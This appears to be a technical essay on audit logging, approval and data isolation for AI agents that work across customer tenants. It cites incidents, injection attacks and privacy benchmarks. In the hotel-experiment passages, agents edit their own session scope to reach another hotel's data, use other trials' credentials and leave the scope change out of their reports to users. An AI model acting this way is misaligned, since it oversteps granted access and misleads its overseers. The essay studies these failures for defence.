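If a reviewer approves a wrong request, the mistake may go unnoticed for months, until tenant B's administrator asks why a support agent read one of B's tables. To answer, the vendor needs a record of who authorised the access, which task it was for, which tenant's data the agent reached, what it read or changed, and when its authority ended.

Even plentiful logs may not show who acted. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because nobody settled whether the agent was acting under its own identity, its user's, or a mixture of the two. If the support agent sometimes uses the engineer's credential, an entry with the engineer's name could mean that either of them opened the table.

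### The fields an entry needs

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance lists the fields organisations should log for agents. Cloudflare lists more fields for its Agent Activity Log, which collects entries from the software that issues credentials, checks requests and controls network traffic.

| Question | Microsoft | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom? | Agent; the user it acted for | Current actor; the principal who started the task |
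| Under what authority? | Role; effective scope | Task template; result of the policy check; component that enforced it |
| For which task? | Correlation identifiers | Task run; correlation identifiers |
| On what? | Resource | Resource or destination; scope requested; scope resolved |
| What happened, and when? | Action; time | Operation; outcome; where available, scope returned and bytes transferred |

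A correlation identifier is a number that several systems attach to their log entries for the same piece of work, so an investigator can trace a request from the harness to the database.

Cloudflare separates the scope an agent requested from the scope the server resolved. This matters most when tools have no tenant argument. A call to `get_reservations` doesn't name a hotel, so the request alone doesn't show whether the server searched one hotel or forty.

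Cloudflare also wants each entry to distinguish reading from creating, updating and deleting. Reading 10,000 records calls for a different response from changing them.

Neither list includes who approved an elevation or when it ends, so a vendor should add both. It should also record the working tenant and the target tenant separately. With a single tenant field, the entry for B's error table would contain B's name but not show that the agent was working for A.

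### The log for tenant B's error table

Here is how the log might look if B's administrator lets the support agent read `export_errors` for 15 minutes. Every entry also contains the task number, 7731.

| Time | Event | Written by | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:12 | Request | Harness | Support agent, for engineer 204, working tenant A. Asks to read `export_errors` in B for 900 seconds. Agent's stated reason. Request hash 9f2c |
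| 10:06:40 | Decision | Approval service | B's administrator approves request 9f2c |
| 10:06:41 | Credential issued | Authorisation server | Credential G-118: engineer 204 as subject, support agent as actor, read `export_errors` in B, expires 10:21:41 |
| 10:07:05 | Use | B's data service | G-118 reads `export_errors`, filter: tenant B, 02:00 to 03:00. Returns 42 rows, all B's |
| 10:09:30 | Refusal | B's data service | G-118 tries to read `customers`. Outside the grant, no rows |
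| 10:12:10 | Use | B's data service | G-118 reads `export_errors`, filter: tenant B, 01:45 to 02:00. Returns 7 rows, all B's |
| 10:21:41 | Expiry | Authorisation server | G-118 expires |
| 10:24:02 | Refusal | B's data service | G-118 tries to read `export_errors`. Credential expired, no rows |

The hash in the decision ties the approval to one exact request, so the vendor can't later present it as approval for something broader. But the vendor also runs the approval service, so it could invent a decision. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's main catalogue of security measures, includes a control for this problem called non-repudiation. The control requires evidence strong enough that people can't later deny actions such as approving a request, and suggests digital signatures. If B's administrator signs the decision with a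 key that only B holds, the vendor can't forge it.

The refusals are as useful as the successful reads. The refused attempt to access `customers` at 10:09 may be the first sign that planted text is steering the agent, so B would want to know about it even though no data left the table. The refusal at 10:24 shows that the data service rejects an expired credential, while the expiry entry alone shows only that the authorisation server treated the credential as expired.

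Some safer designs produce fewer warnings that an agent is trying to reach another tenant. When Baig and colleagues tested MCP tools that didn't take a hotel number, agents couldn't name another hotel, so the server had no such attempts to log. Their command-line version did log these attempts, and all 13 Gemini agents tried to reach the second hotel. A vendor that removes the tenant argument should therefore watch for other signs of attempted access, such as malformed calls.

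Four separate systems wrote these entries, so their clocks have to agree. If the data service's clock were ten minutes fast, the permitted read at 10:12 would appear to come after the credential expired. NIST includes an option to combine logs from several systems into one trail, with a stated tolerance for time differences.

### Access that leaves no entry

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, that could have given an attacker control of almost any organisation's tenant. According to his account, *One Token to rule them all*, Microsoft's own services used undocumented credentials called actor tokens to act for users when communicating with one another, and an older directory interface, the Azure AD Graph API, didn't properly check which tenant a token came from. With a token from a test tenant, Mollema could act as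 any user in another tenant, including a Global Administrator.

Microsoft's systems logged nothing when they issued an actor token, and any log entry would have been in the attacker's tenant anyway. The old interface didn't log reads either. So an attacker could have copied users' personal details, security policies and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops without creating a record in the victim's tenant.

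Changes usually produced an audit entry, but under the name of the administrator the attacker was impersonating. Unusually, these entries combined the administrator's user name with the display name of a Microsoft product such as Exchange. Mollema and two other researchers used this to write a search that customers can run on their own logs to find suspicious changes, though it can't find reads.

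Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later. In August Microsoft also stopped applications from using their own credentials to obtain actor tokens for the old interface. It published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September. Mollema reports that Microsoft found no abuse in its internal telemetry. Customers can't confirm that no one used the flaw to read their data, because they never had a log of reads.

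An empty log can prove that nobody read tenant B's data, but only if every route to the data writes to that log. A vendor can test this by putting a harmless marked record in a test tenant, reading it through every interface (including old and internal ones), and checking that each read appears in the log. Logging can also fail in a system that normally works. NIST's catalogue includes an option to shut a system down, fully or partly, when its audit logging fails. For elevated access, the data service could refuse any cross-tenant read that it can't log.

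### Entries under the wrong name

An entry normally shows whose credential the server accepted, but not necessarily who used it. In Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment, some agents called the server with session files that belonged to other trials, and the server recorded those calls under the trials named in the files. As a result, one Claude agent appeared in the log to have obeyed an injected instruction, although it had read no other hotel's data.

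The researchers caught the mistake because each trial ran only once and its calls fell within a few minutes, so a call at any other time had to come from another agent. Timing is rarely this useful on a busy platform. If an engineer's agent runs all day and someone copies its credential, the real and false entries overlap in time. Baig and colleagues point out that most production logs have the same weakness.

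Binding a token to a key, as DPoP does, makes misattribution less likely, but it doesn't help if a manager and their agent share the token and the key. They need separate credentials, or a token whose `act` field identifies the agent. Microsoft also warns against giving several agents the same secret, because then nobody can tell which agent acted.

The vendor should also log the scope that the server actually applied. In the same experiment, twelve agents reached another hotel by changing the stored scope of their own session. The researchers' first detector flagged agents that used a different scope file from the one they had received, which caught five of the twelve. The other seven had edited the original file. The researchers found all twelve by comparing the hotel each call was scoped to with the hotel assigned to the task.

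### Entries that omit the filter

The audit record on the hotel platform lists the tables that each query touched but not the filter it applied. Suppose a manager is entitled to hotels A and B, and an agent working on A reads B's bookings by mistake. Compare the entry that a list of tables would produce with one that includes the filter:

```
Tables only:  10:07  manager-17  read  reservations
With filter:  10:07  manager-17  read  reservations
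              task: hotel A   filter: hotel B   rows: 42, all hotel B
```

The first version would look the same if the agent had correctly read hotel A. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their log can't distinguish the two cases. This matters a lot in cross-tenant work, where using the wrong permitted tenant may be the only mistake.

When developers wrote joins as ordinary SQL, the log used to record only the main table. A query that joined bookings to the shared guest registry could therefore return other hotels' guests without the registry appearing in the log. The query builder now records every joined table.

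NIST's catalogue has an option to record query parameters for data sets that contain personal information. These parameters may themselves be personal information, since a search for a guest by telephone number puts the number in the log. The vendor can record tenant and date filters in full and replace values such as telephone numbers with hashes made with a secret key. An investigator with the key could still check whether an agent had searched for a particular guest.

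A correct filter can still return the wrong rows, for example if a reused database connection carries the previous user's scope. Counting the returned rows by tenant is safer than copying the tenant from the request, because an audit entry with a copied tenant would look the same even if the query returned another tenant's rows. Baig and colleagues found a similar fault in one of their own tests, which could never fail because it recorded a fixed verdict instead of calculating it from the query's result.

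### Logs that the customer can't see

A provider's agent may also work in places that the customer's logs don't cover. Chatbots built on Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for customer-service chatbots, can run small pieces of custom code. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) found that someone with permission to edit one chatbot could take control of every chatbot in the same customer's project that used custom code. The attacker could then read conversations and make the chatbots ask people for their passwords.

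The custom code ran in an environment that Google managed and customers couldn't inspect. Google's Cloud Logging didn't record the malicious change there. The attacker could also restore the chatbot's visible settings, so the customer's console would look normal while the change remained active.

The Hacker News (2026) describes detection by customers as hard but not impossible. Varonis recommends that customers search their logs for unusual edits to chatbots and for failed requests with unexpected error messages.

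Varonis reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June. Varonis knows of no attacks before the fix, and the takeover it describes stayed within one customer's project, so this was not a breach between tenants. The flaw does show that a customer's log may not cover activity inside the provider's own environment. B would have the same problem if the support agent read B's data through an internal service whose log only the vendor could see.

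B can ask for a list of every component that can reach its data, with a note of which ones write to the log B receives. Cloudflare similarly says of its own design that encrypted traffic, activity outside its controls and failures in the logging system all leave gaps, and that organisations should make those gaps explicit.

### Why the agent's own account isn't evidence

An organisation needs to log an agent's tool calls, the scopes and the decisions of the systems that received the calls, as well as the agent's response. Agents usually finish a task by describing what they did, but Microsoft says that logging only the model's response "creates an audit trail that looks present but is useless for forensics".

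Planted text can influence what an agent reports as well as what it does, so Cloudflare accepts a model's report only as a supplement to entries from outside the model. Agents can also leave things out without being told to. None of the twelve agents that changed their own scope mentioned it in their answers to the user, which contained a hotel comparison but no account of how the agent had obtained it.

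The agent's explanation is still worth keeping, in a field labelled as the agent's claim. It can show what B's administrator read before approving the request. If the explanation repeats a phrase from a customer's ticket, it can also help an investigator find planted text. Cloudflare points out that useful logging doesn't require keeping every prompt and response, which would create another large store of customer data to protect.

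### A copy for each tenant

If only the vendor holds the record, B has to rely on the organisation whose conduct is in question. B therefore needs its own copy of the entries about its data. A needs a copy too, because its task led to the access and it may later have to explain where the information in its ticket came from.

NIST observes that when a request passes between organisations, the first system often records the individual, while later systems record only that the request came from someone authorised. B's log might then identify the requester only as "vendor support". NIST also notes that one organisation's records may not be enough to judge whether someone in another used data properly. For example, B can see that the agent read 49 rows, but only the vendor and A know whether A's ticket required them.

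Like the approval request, the copies have to protect each tenant's confidentiality. The vendor can keep one full record and give each tenant a different version:

| Field | Vendor's record | B's copy | A's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working tenant | A | Another customer | A |
| Target tenant | B | B | Another customer |
| Reason | Full text | The general version that B's administrator saw | Full text, without B's name |
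| Table, filter and rows | Full details | Full details | Data read outside your tenant |
| Engineer | Name | Staff reference | Staff reference |
| Task number | 7731 | Reference unique to B's copy | Reference unique to A's copy |

The references differ so that someone who sees both copies can't match them by number. The vendor keeps the list that links them and can identify the engineer if B has a complaint.

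This arrangement lets the vendor hide things from both tenants, so an independent auditor should be able to see the full record in a dispute. Each tenant's copy can include a hash of the full entry, which the auditor recalculates and compares to detect whether the vendor has changed the entry. The vendor has to add a long random value to the entry before hashing it. Otherwise B, who already knows most of the entry, could try the names of the vendor's 200 customers until the hash matched, and so learn that the other customer was A.

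### Append-only storage and hash chains

An administrator with enough access could remove the refused read at 10:09 from the log. Append-only storage is meant to prevent this by letting software add entries but not change or delete them. Cloudflare's log is append-only, but Cloudflare relies on the storage system to provide evidence of tampering. NIST's options include write-once media, a separate machine for the logs, and a rule that two people must authorise any deletion. NIST also recommends that different people administer access control and the audit system.

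A hash chain makes tampering detectable. The hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone deletes the fifth entry, the refusal, the hash of the sixth no longer matches the entries before it.

Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by deleting the entry and recalculating every later hash. The vendor therefore needs to send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as B, perhaps once an hour. From then on, B can detect any change to the earlier entries. The vendor could still alter entries written since it last sent a hash, so a shorter interval gives better protection. A separate chain for each tenant lets B check its own copy without seeing anyone else's entries.

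A chain protects entries only after software has written them. If a thief used the engineer's credential, the chain preserves an entry recorded under the engineer's name. A chain over an Entra tenant's audit log would have stayed intact while an attacker read the whole directory through the old interface, because those reads produced no log entries.

### What the rules require

NIST's catalogue includes a control that requires organisations to log the execution of privileged functions. STIG Viewer's *Log Use of Privileged Functions* lists this control in the baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. US federal rules make the catalogue the baseline for federal information systems, according to the US Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standard* (2024), which also applies to contractors and cloud services. A vendor that runs a platform for a federal agency can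 therefore expect to face the logging requirement.

It is less clear whether reading another tenant's table counts as a privileged function. NIST's examples include creating accounts, changing security controls and managing cryptographic keys. Granting elevated access resembles these, but a read made with that access looks like ordinary use. The vendor should therefore state in its policy that it logs both the grant and the reads.

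NIST requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where, its source and outcome, and the identities involved. A log could meet this requirement without recording the approver, the task or the tenant filter.

In the United States, the audit controls standard in the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires healthcare organisations, and vendors that handle electronic health information for them, to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in the systems holding it. A vendor that stores patient records for forty clinics therefore has to review its logs as well as keep them. The standard doesn't prescribe log fields, so the vendor decides whether an entry shows which clinic's records an agent read.

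The EU AI Act contains more specific duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission may limit the duties for some of these products where other EU law gives equal protection.

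A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The agent that investigates failed exports probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that screens job applicants for several client companies probably is. Even for a high-risk agent, the logging duties are mainly about finding risks and monitoring how the system works, so a log could satisfy them without showing that the agent had used one client's applicants in a search for another.

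### Whether good logging can replace approval

Some people who dislike approval prompts would let agents cross tenant boundaries freely, log everything and deal with misuse afterwards. This has some merit because approval is slow, reviewers miss many wrong requests, and an investigator who sees what the agent did has better information than an approver who sees only what it proposes to do. If a manager has authority over both hotels and the agent only reads occupancy figures, a good log is probably enough.

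Reviewing logs afterward is a poor substitute for preventing improper access when the data belongs to someone else. The agent in the example read B's rows in seconds, and once those rows have reached a model provider, a ticket or a competitor, nobody can undo the disclosure. If the vendor reviews its logs once a week, B will learn of an improper read three or four days later on average.

Investigating 1,000 elevations afterwards, at 15 minutes each, would take 250 hours, five times as long as the careful reviewer needs beforehand. Checking only a small sample would miss most of the wrong reads. A log may also deter an employee who could lose their job, but not a model that is following planted text.

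Logging also can't replace consent. If B never agreed to let the agent read its error table, an accurate log entry for the read is good evidence that the vendor exceeded its authority. If B's contract permits some reads in advance, good logging makes that permission safer, provided that B receives each entry within a minute and can revoke access immediately. For exports, deletions and tables of personal data, a minute may be too long, so B should approve the request first.

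## What happens to a tenant's data after elevation ends

When tenant B's grant expires, the support agent can't read any more of B's error table, but it still has the 49 rows it already read, because revoking a credential affects only later requests. The software around the agent may also have copied those rows to several places that people don't usually think of as holding B's data.

| Where the copy is | What it contains | How it could reach A |
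|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model reads before each reply, including the rows | The model repeats a row in an answer |
| Memory | Notes the agent saves for later tasks | The agent looks up a note while working for A |
| Cache | Results of recent queries, saved to avoid running them again | A similar query for A returns B's result |
| Search index | Searchable copies of documents, including tickets the agent wrote | Someone at A searches for the error |
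| Trace | A recording of the whole run, for debugging | An engineer attaches it to A's ticket |

### From B's error table to A's ticket

Here is how one of B's customers could end up in A's ticket without anyone attacking the system:

1. At 10:07 the agent reads 42 rows from B's table, and the harness adds them to the model's context. One error message contains a customer's email address.
2. At 10:15 the conversation has become long, so the harness has the model condense it. The summary says that an export failed on a line break in a customer's record, and includes the email address. It doesn't mention tenant B.
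3. At 10:21 the credential for B expires.
4. At 10:40 the engineer asks the agent to update A's ticket. The agent uses its ordinary credential for A and explains the fault, with the email address as an example.
5. Overnight, the vendor's software adds the ticket to A's search index. A week later an employee of A asks why exports fail, and the agent finds the ticket and repeats the address.

Every access check in this sequence was correct. B had approved the read, the credential expired on time, and the agent was allowed to write to A's ticket. The last entry in B's log is the agent's refused read at 10:24.

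*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "cross-context leakage" for cases such as a customer service agent looking up one user's account balance and later mentioning it to another user. Many benchmarks can't detect such leaks because they clear the agent's memory between tasks.

Memory can leak data even if the agent never saves a complete record. In an example from *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), an agent for a research group saves one scientist's preferred methods in shared notes. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the scientist's unpublished research. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that simple memory systems have the same weakness as unfiltered document search. A note about B's export fault closely resembles a question about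 A's, so such a system would retrieve it.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns about cache keys that don't separate tenants. If the vendor's software saves tenant B's result under "export_errors, 02:00 to 03:00", a later query about tenant A's errors in the same hour can return B's rows. Adding the tenant to the key prevents this, and the vendor should also delete the cached result when the grant ends.

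A vendor can look for leftover copies with a test similar to the one in *Who Remembers What?* (2026). The paper plants private facts in files the agent may come across, then checks whether the facts appear in the record of the run, the user's own memory store or another user's. The vendor could put a made-up name in a test tenant's error table, let a grant expire, and search every store that serves other tenants for that name.

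### How well models keep information back

Once B's rows are in the context, the model decides whether to repeat them. Two 2026 studies measured how well models make this kind of decision.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent had to gather information and send some of it to managers, staff, peers, other departments or people outside the company. In the standard setup, each task had four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't see. Another model labeled which items the agent had disclosed, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 83% to 91% of the time.

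The nine models disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but sent only 53% of the items the recipient needed. GPT-5 sent 93% of the needed items but disclosed something sensitive in 27.8% of tasks. Messages to outsiders, the closest match to a ticket for another tenant, were generally safer, but disclosure rates still ranged from 8.3% to 45.8%.

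Instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its leak rate only from 27.8% to 21.3%, and also reduced the share of needed items it sent from 93% to 81%. The leak rate nearly doubled when the simulated user listed relevant sources without removing the sensitive ones. An engineer who tells the support agent to "include everything from the export logs" could have the same effect.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks used only one company's data, so the percentages don't predict how often a current agent would leak data between tenants. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including newer ones. In one part, each model controlled access to information, such as salaries, that only some users were allowed to see. Simulated users questioned it for up to ten rounds, and some lied about their authorisation, applied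 pressure or pretended to be someone else.

Models lost privacy points for telling an unauthorised user something protected, and utility points for failing to help an authorised one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility. GLM-5.3 had the best balance, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 at the start to 91.1 by the tenth round, and a short test would have missed most of that decline.

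Yang and colleagues also reran the sessions for four of the models without the other users. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score then fell by 6.6 points over the session instead of 20.2. GPT-5.2, by contrast, disclosed protected information in 32% of sessions when alone with the attacker and in none when other users were present. A vendor therefore can't assume that a model that protects information in one setting will protect it in another.

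*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives two reasons for such failures. Developers train most models to talk to one user at a time, so they don't reliably track which information belongs to whom. Agents also pass work to one another in ordinary prose, so the receiving agent can't tell what the sender included on purpose and what it should have removed. The summary in step 2 of the example has both problems.

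### A separate run with a fixed-format result

The vendor can avoid relying on the model's discretion by keeping B's rows out of A's conversation. The harness starts a separate run that can read B's table but can't write to A's ticket. The agent working for A receives only a result such as this:

```
{ "same_error": "yes", "rows_checked": 49 }
```

Cloudflare explains how to enforce such a format. Ordinary software outside the model checks the result, stores it and gives the model an identifier tied to the task and tenant. The model's only tool for posting results accepts that identifier and sends the stored result to a fixed destination. In Cloudflare's finance example, the result can contain only a status and totals. It has a size limit and no free-text field, so the model can't add a customer's details as a comment.

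Numbers can still carry data. Two six-digit totals can hold a ten-digit telephone number if planted text causes the model to put one there. Even yes-or-no answers can leak data if there are enough of them, because 34 can distinguish more than ten billion possibilities. The vendor should therefore calculate totals with fixed code where it can, and limit both the questions and the number of runs. Cloudflare acknowledges that its design can't prevent a leak through an overly broad output format.

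For A's failed export, "yes" is probably enough. The support engineer learns that the fault is in the shared service and can pass the problem to the team that runs it. "Yes" is less useful if the cause is subtle, because someone with access to both tenants then has to compare the two failures in detail, and B has to agree to that.

The two runs must also be separate in practice. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported that ChatGPT's containers for different accounts, which weren't supposed to communicate, could all use the same internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that one account's container could read what another had stored there. In Check Point's demonstration, email data from one user's connected Gmail account reached another account's session. No one had granted either account access to the other, so a log of elevations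 would not have recorded the transfer.

eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* says that OpenAI confirmed it had taken the service out of use, and that the route was already closed when Check Point finished its report. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a similar failure in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, where agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared package service. A vendor that relies on separate runs has to check every service that both can write to, including those that only deliver software.

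### Closing the exits before the data arrives

Sometimes an agent needs to read B's rows itself and reason about them. Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet is designed to restrict what the agent can do with protected data before the model sees it. For B's error table, it would work like this:

1. The vendor's policy states in advance that reading B's table is a protected event, and lists what the agent loses when it happens.
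2. The agent requests the rows. The harness receives them but keeps them out of the model's context.
3. Every component that enforces the policy switches to the restricted state and confirms that it has done so. The harness stops work that began under the old rules, and the network closes or rechecks open connections.
4. The harness gives the rows to the model only after all the confirmations arrive. If one is missing, the model never gets the rows.

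In Cloudflare's example, a finance agent has read a payment processor's report, and the ratchet has removed its access to the processor's support system. The agent then reads a ledger containing planted instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. It tries, but the harness blocks the attempt. The network would also block a direct connection to the same destination.

The vendor has to decide which routes data can leave by. A's ticket is on the vendor's own platform, so a rule that blocks only outside addresses would not stop data from reaching it. Data can also leave through the agent's memory, because a note saved now can reach A next week. Cloudflare partly addresses this by checking restored memory before a new task starts, and by either restricting a task with unclassified inputs from the start or not running it.

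The ratchet's restrictions never loosen during a task, and a person can't reset them. Once the agent has read B's rows, it can't finish A's ticket in free text, even if the text has nothing to do with B, so that work needs a newly authorised task. Cloudflare accepts that broad restrictions will block some harmless actions, but gives no figures for how often. The ratchet suits a task that reads protected data near the end better than one that has to alternate between two tenants.

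### Labels and the trouble with text

A more flexible approach is to label each piece of data and restrict only the items whose labels require it. Cloudflare suggests that every document, tool result and cached answer carry a record of where it came from and under whose authority. Software would compare this label with the current user's permissions before adding the item to the context, and again before releasing any output.

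The first comparison is fairly easy, because the harness can identify the rows that B's data service supplied. The second is hard because the model's answer is new text, and no one can easily tell which of its words depend on B's rows. If the agent writes "exports fail when an address contains a line break", that information may have come from B's data, A's logs or the model's training.

Information-flow control, the branch of computer security that studies labels, has a safe rule for this. If a model reads items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its output gets all their labels:

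L(output) = L(*x*₁) ∪ L(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ L(*x*ₙ)

Here L(*x*) is the set of tenants whose data *x* may contain, and a reader must have permission for every tenant in the set. After the support agent reads B's rows, everything it writes is labeled {A, B}, so nobody at A may read even a sentence about A's own logs. If one agent checks 200 tenants in a single conversation, its final report is labeled with all 200, and no customer may read any of it.

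*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, and says that combining all the labels is currently the only safe approach for a language model. *GIF* (2026) explains that this is because any word a model reads may weakly affect any later word it writes. It proposes measuring how much information about a passage shows in the output, so that software can ignore very small effects. This would make labels more useful, but someone would have to decide how much of B's information can be disclosed to A, and even a few letters can reveal a customer's surname.

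The vendor also needs a way to release information on purpose, which security researchers call declassification. For example, B could agree in advance to let the vendor tell other customers whether a known fault in the shared service also occurred at B. Software could then remove B's label from that yes-or-no answer and leave it on everything else.

### What information-flow control has achieved

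FIDES and CaMeL, two systems from 2025, enforce their rules outside the model. FIDES applies the combined-label rule to agents. *SPA* (2026) explains that FIDES keeps one label for how sensitive the context is and another for how far to trust it, and updates both as the model reads more. FIDES blocks tool calls that would violate either limit. CaMeL separates the steps of a plan from the data those steps handle, which restricts how outside data can influence the agent, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

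*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results so far on disclosure. Its system, FlowSeal, labels records by owner according to where they came from, so the model doesn't have to recognise sensitive data. Software then checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent identifies the action as affecting privacy. The software calls a model only when the content itself needs judging. That model receives the protected records and the proposed output, but not the agent's conversation, so someone who has manipulated the conversation can't use it to influence the check.

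Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal limited disclosure to between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. This large gain in privacy came with a small loss in ordinary task performance, where agents using FlowSeal scored 72.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. However, Shim and colleagues assume that the attacker is someone talking to the agent and leave prompt injection to other defences, so their tests don't cover an instruction planted in B's error table. Their system also protects one person's data from outsiders, which is simpler than keeping 200 customers' data separate.

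Other systems follow data over longer periods. Ji and colleagues' privilege-escalation defence also traces context across several rounds of conversation, and agents using it complete tasks about as often as unprotected ones. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) describes a system that tracks data even after a model has paraphrased it, used it to make a decision or saved it to memory for a later session. On 400 test scenarios, the system detected such flows much better than FIDES. But it runs after the agent has finished, so it could help B find out that its customer's address reached A's ticket but couldn't prevent it.

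### Checking again at every turn

A harness usually checks permission when the agent fetches data, then sends the whole conversation to the model each time it needs a reply. Arceo and Narsing say data can leak between tenants this way, because nothing rechecks the earlier messages. They recommend storing each tenant's conversations separately and checking authorisation at every turn. Their software also filters stored records by the current user's permissions each time it reads them.

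In the export example, a check at 10:40 would find that the grant for B had expired and remove the 49 rows before the model updated A's ticket. But the summary from 10:15 would remain, because the agent wrote it and nothing marks it as B's. To be safe, the harness would have to remove everything the model wrote after the first read at 10:07. It could restore a saved copy of the conversation from just before then and add only the approved result. The agent would lose some of its work on A's problem, but that is acceptable in a fifteen-minute investigation.

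Repeated checks can't retrieve what the agent has already sent. If it updated A's ticket at 10:20, while the grant was still valid, a check at 10:40 is too late. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model might disclose anything in its context, so they apply their main controls before data enters that context.

### How far each view has an answer

**Standing delegation** handles retained data least well, because the access doesn't end and there is no obvious moment to delete anything. A provider's agent that works for forty clients in one long conversation can build up data from all forty. The provider can start a new conversation for each client and keep separate memories, but the delegation itself doesn't require this.

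Taking the choice of tenant away from the model works well when each run covers one tenant, because tenant B's rows then never enter tenant A's context. Only the result passed between runs still needs to be controlled, and Cloudflare's fixed formats and ratchet are both ways to do that.

When a person approves the request, B can set conditions on the agent's output as well as on what it reads. The request could have two more fields, one for what the agent may report to A and one for when the vendor must delete its copies. B's administrator can't see the vendor's caches or memory stores, so the vendor's software has to enforce both conditions.

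Automated decisions can take the agent's earlier actions into account. A rule could refuse any write to A's ticket after the agent has read B's data, much as the ratchet does. If a reasoning engine instead has to judge whether a sentence reveals B's data, the vendor is again relying on a model's discretion.

None of these approaches fully handles one agent that serves several people with different permissions in the same conversation. Cloudflare writes that it is "not comfortable saying that multiplayer access control can be built end to end today". Existing standards can identify the people and agents, but none tracks who may see each item as it passes through search, shared context, text generation, caching and delivery. A and B share no data, so limiting the agent to what both may see would leave it almost nothing to use, and the vendor has to keep their work in separate runs.
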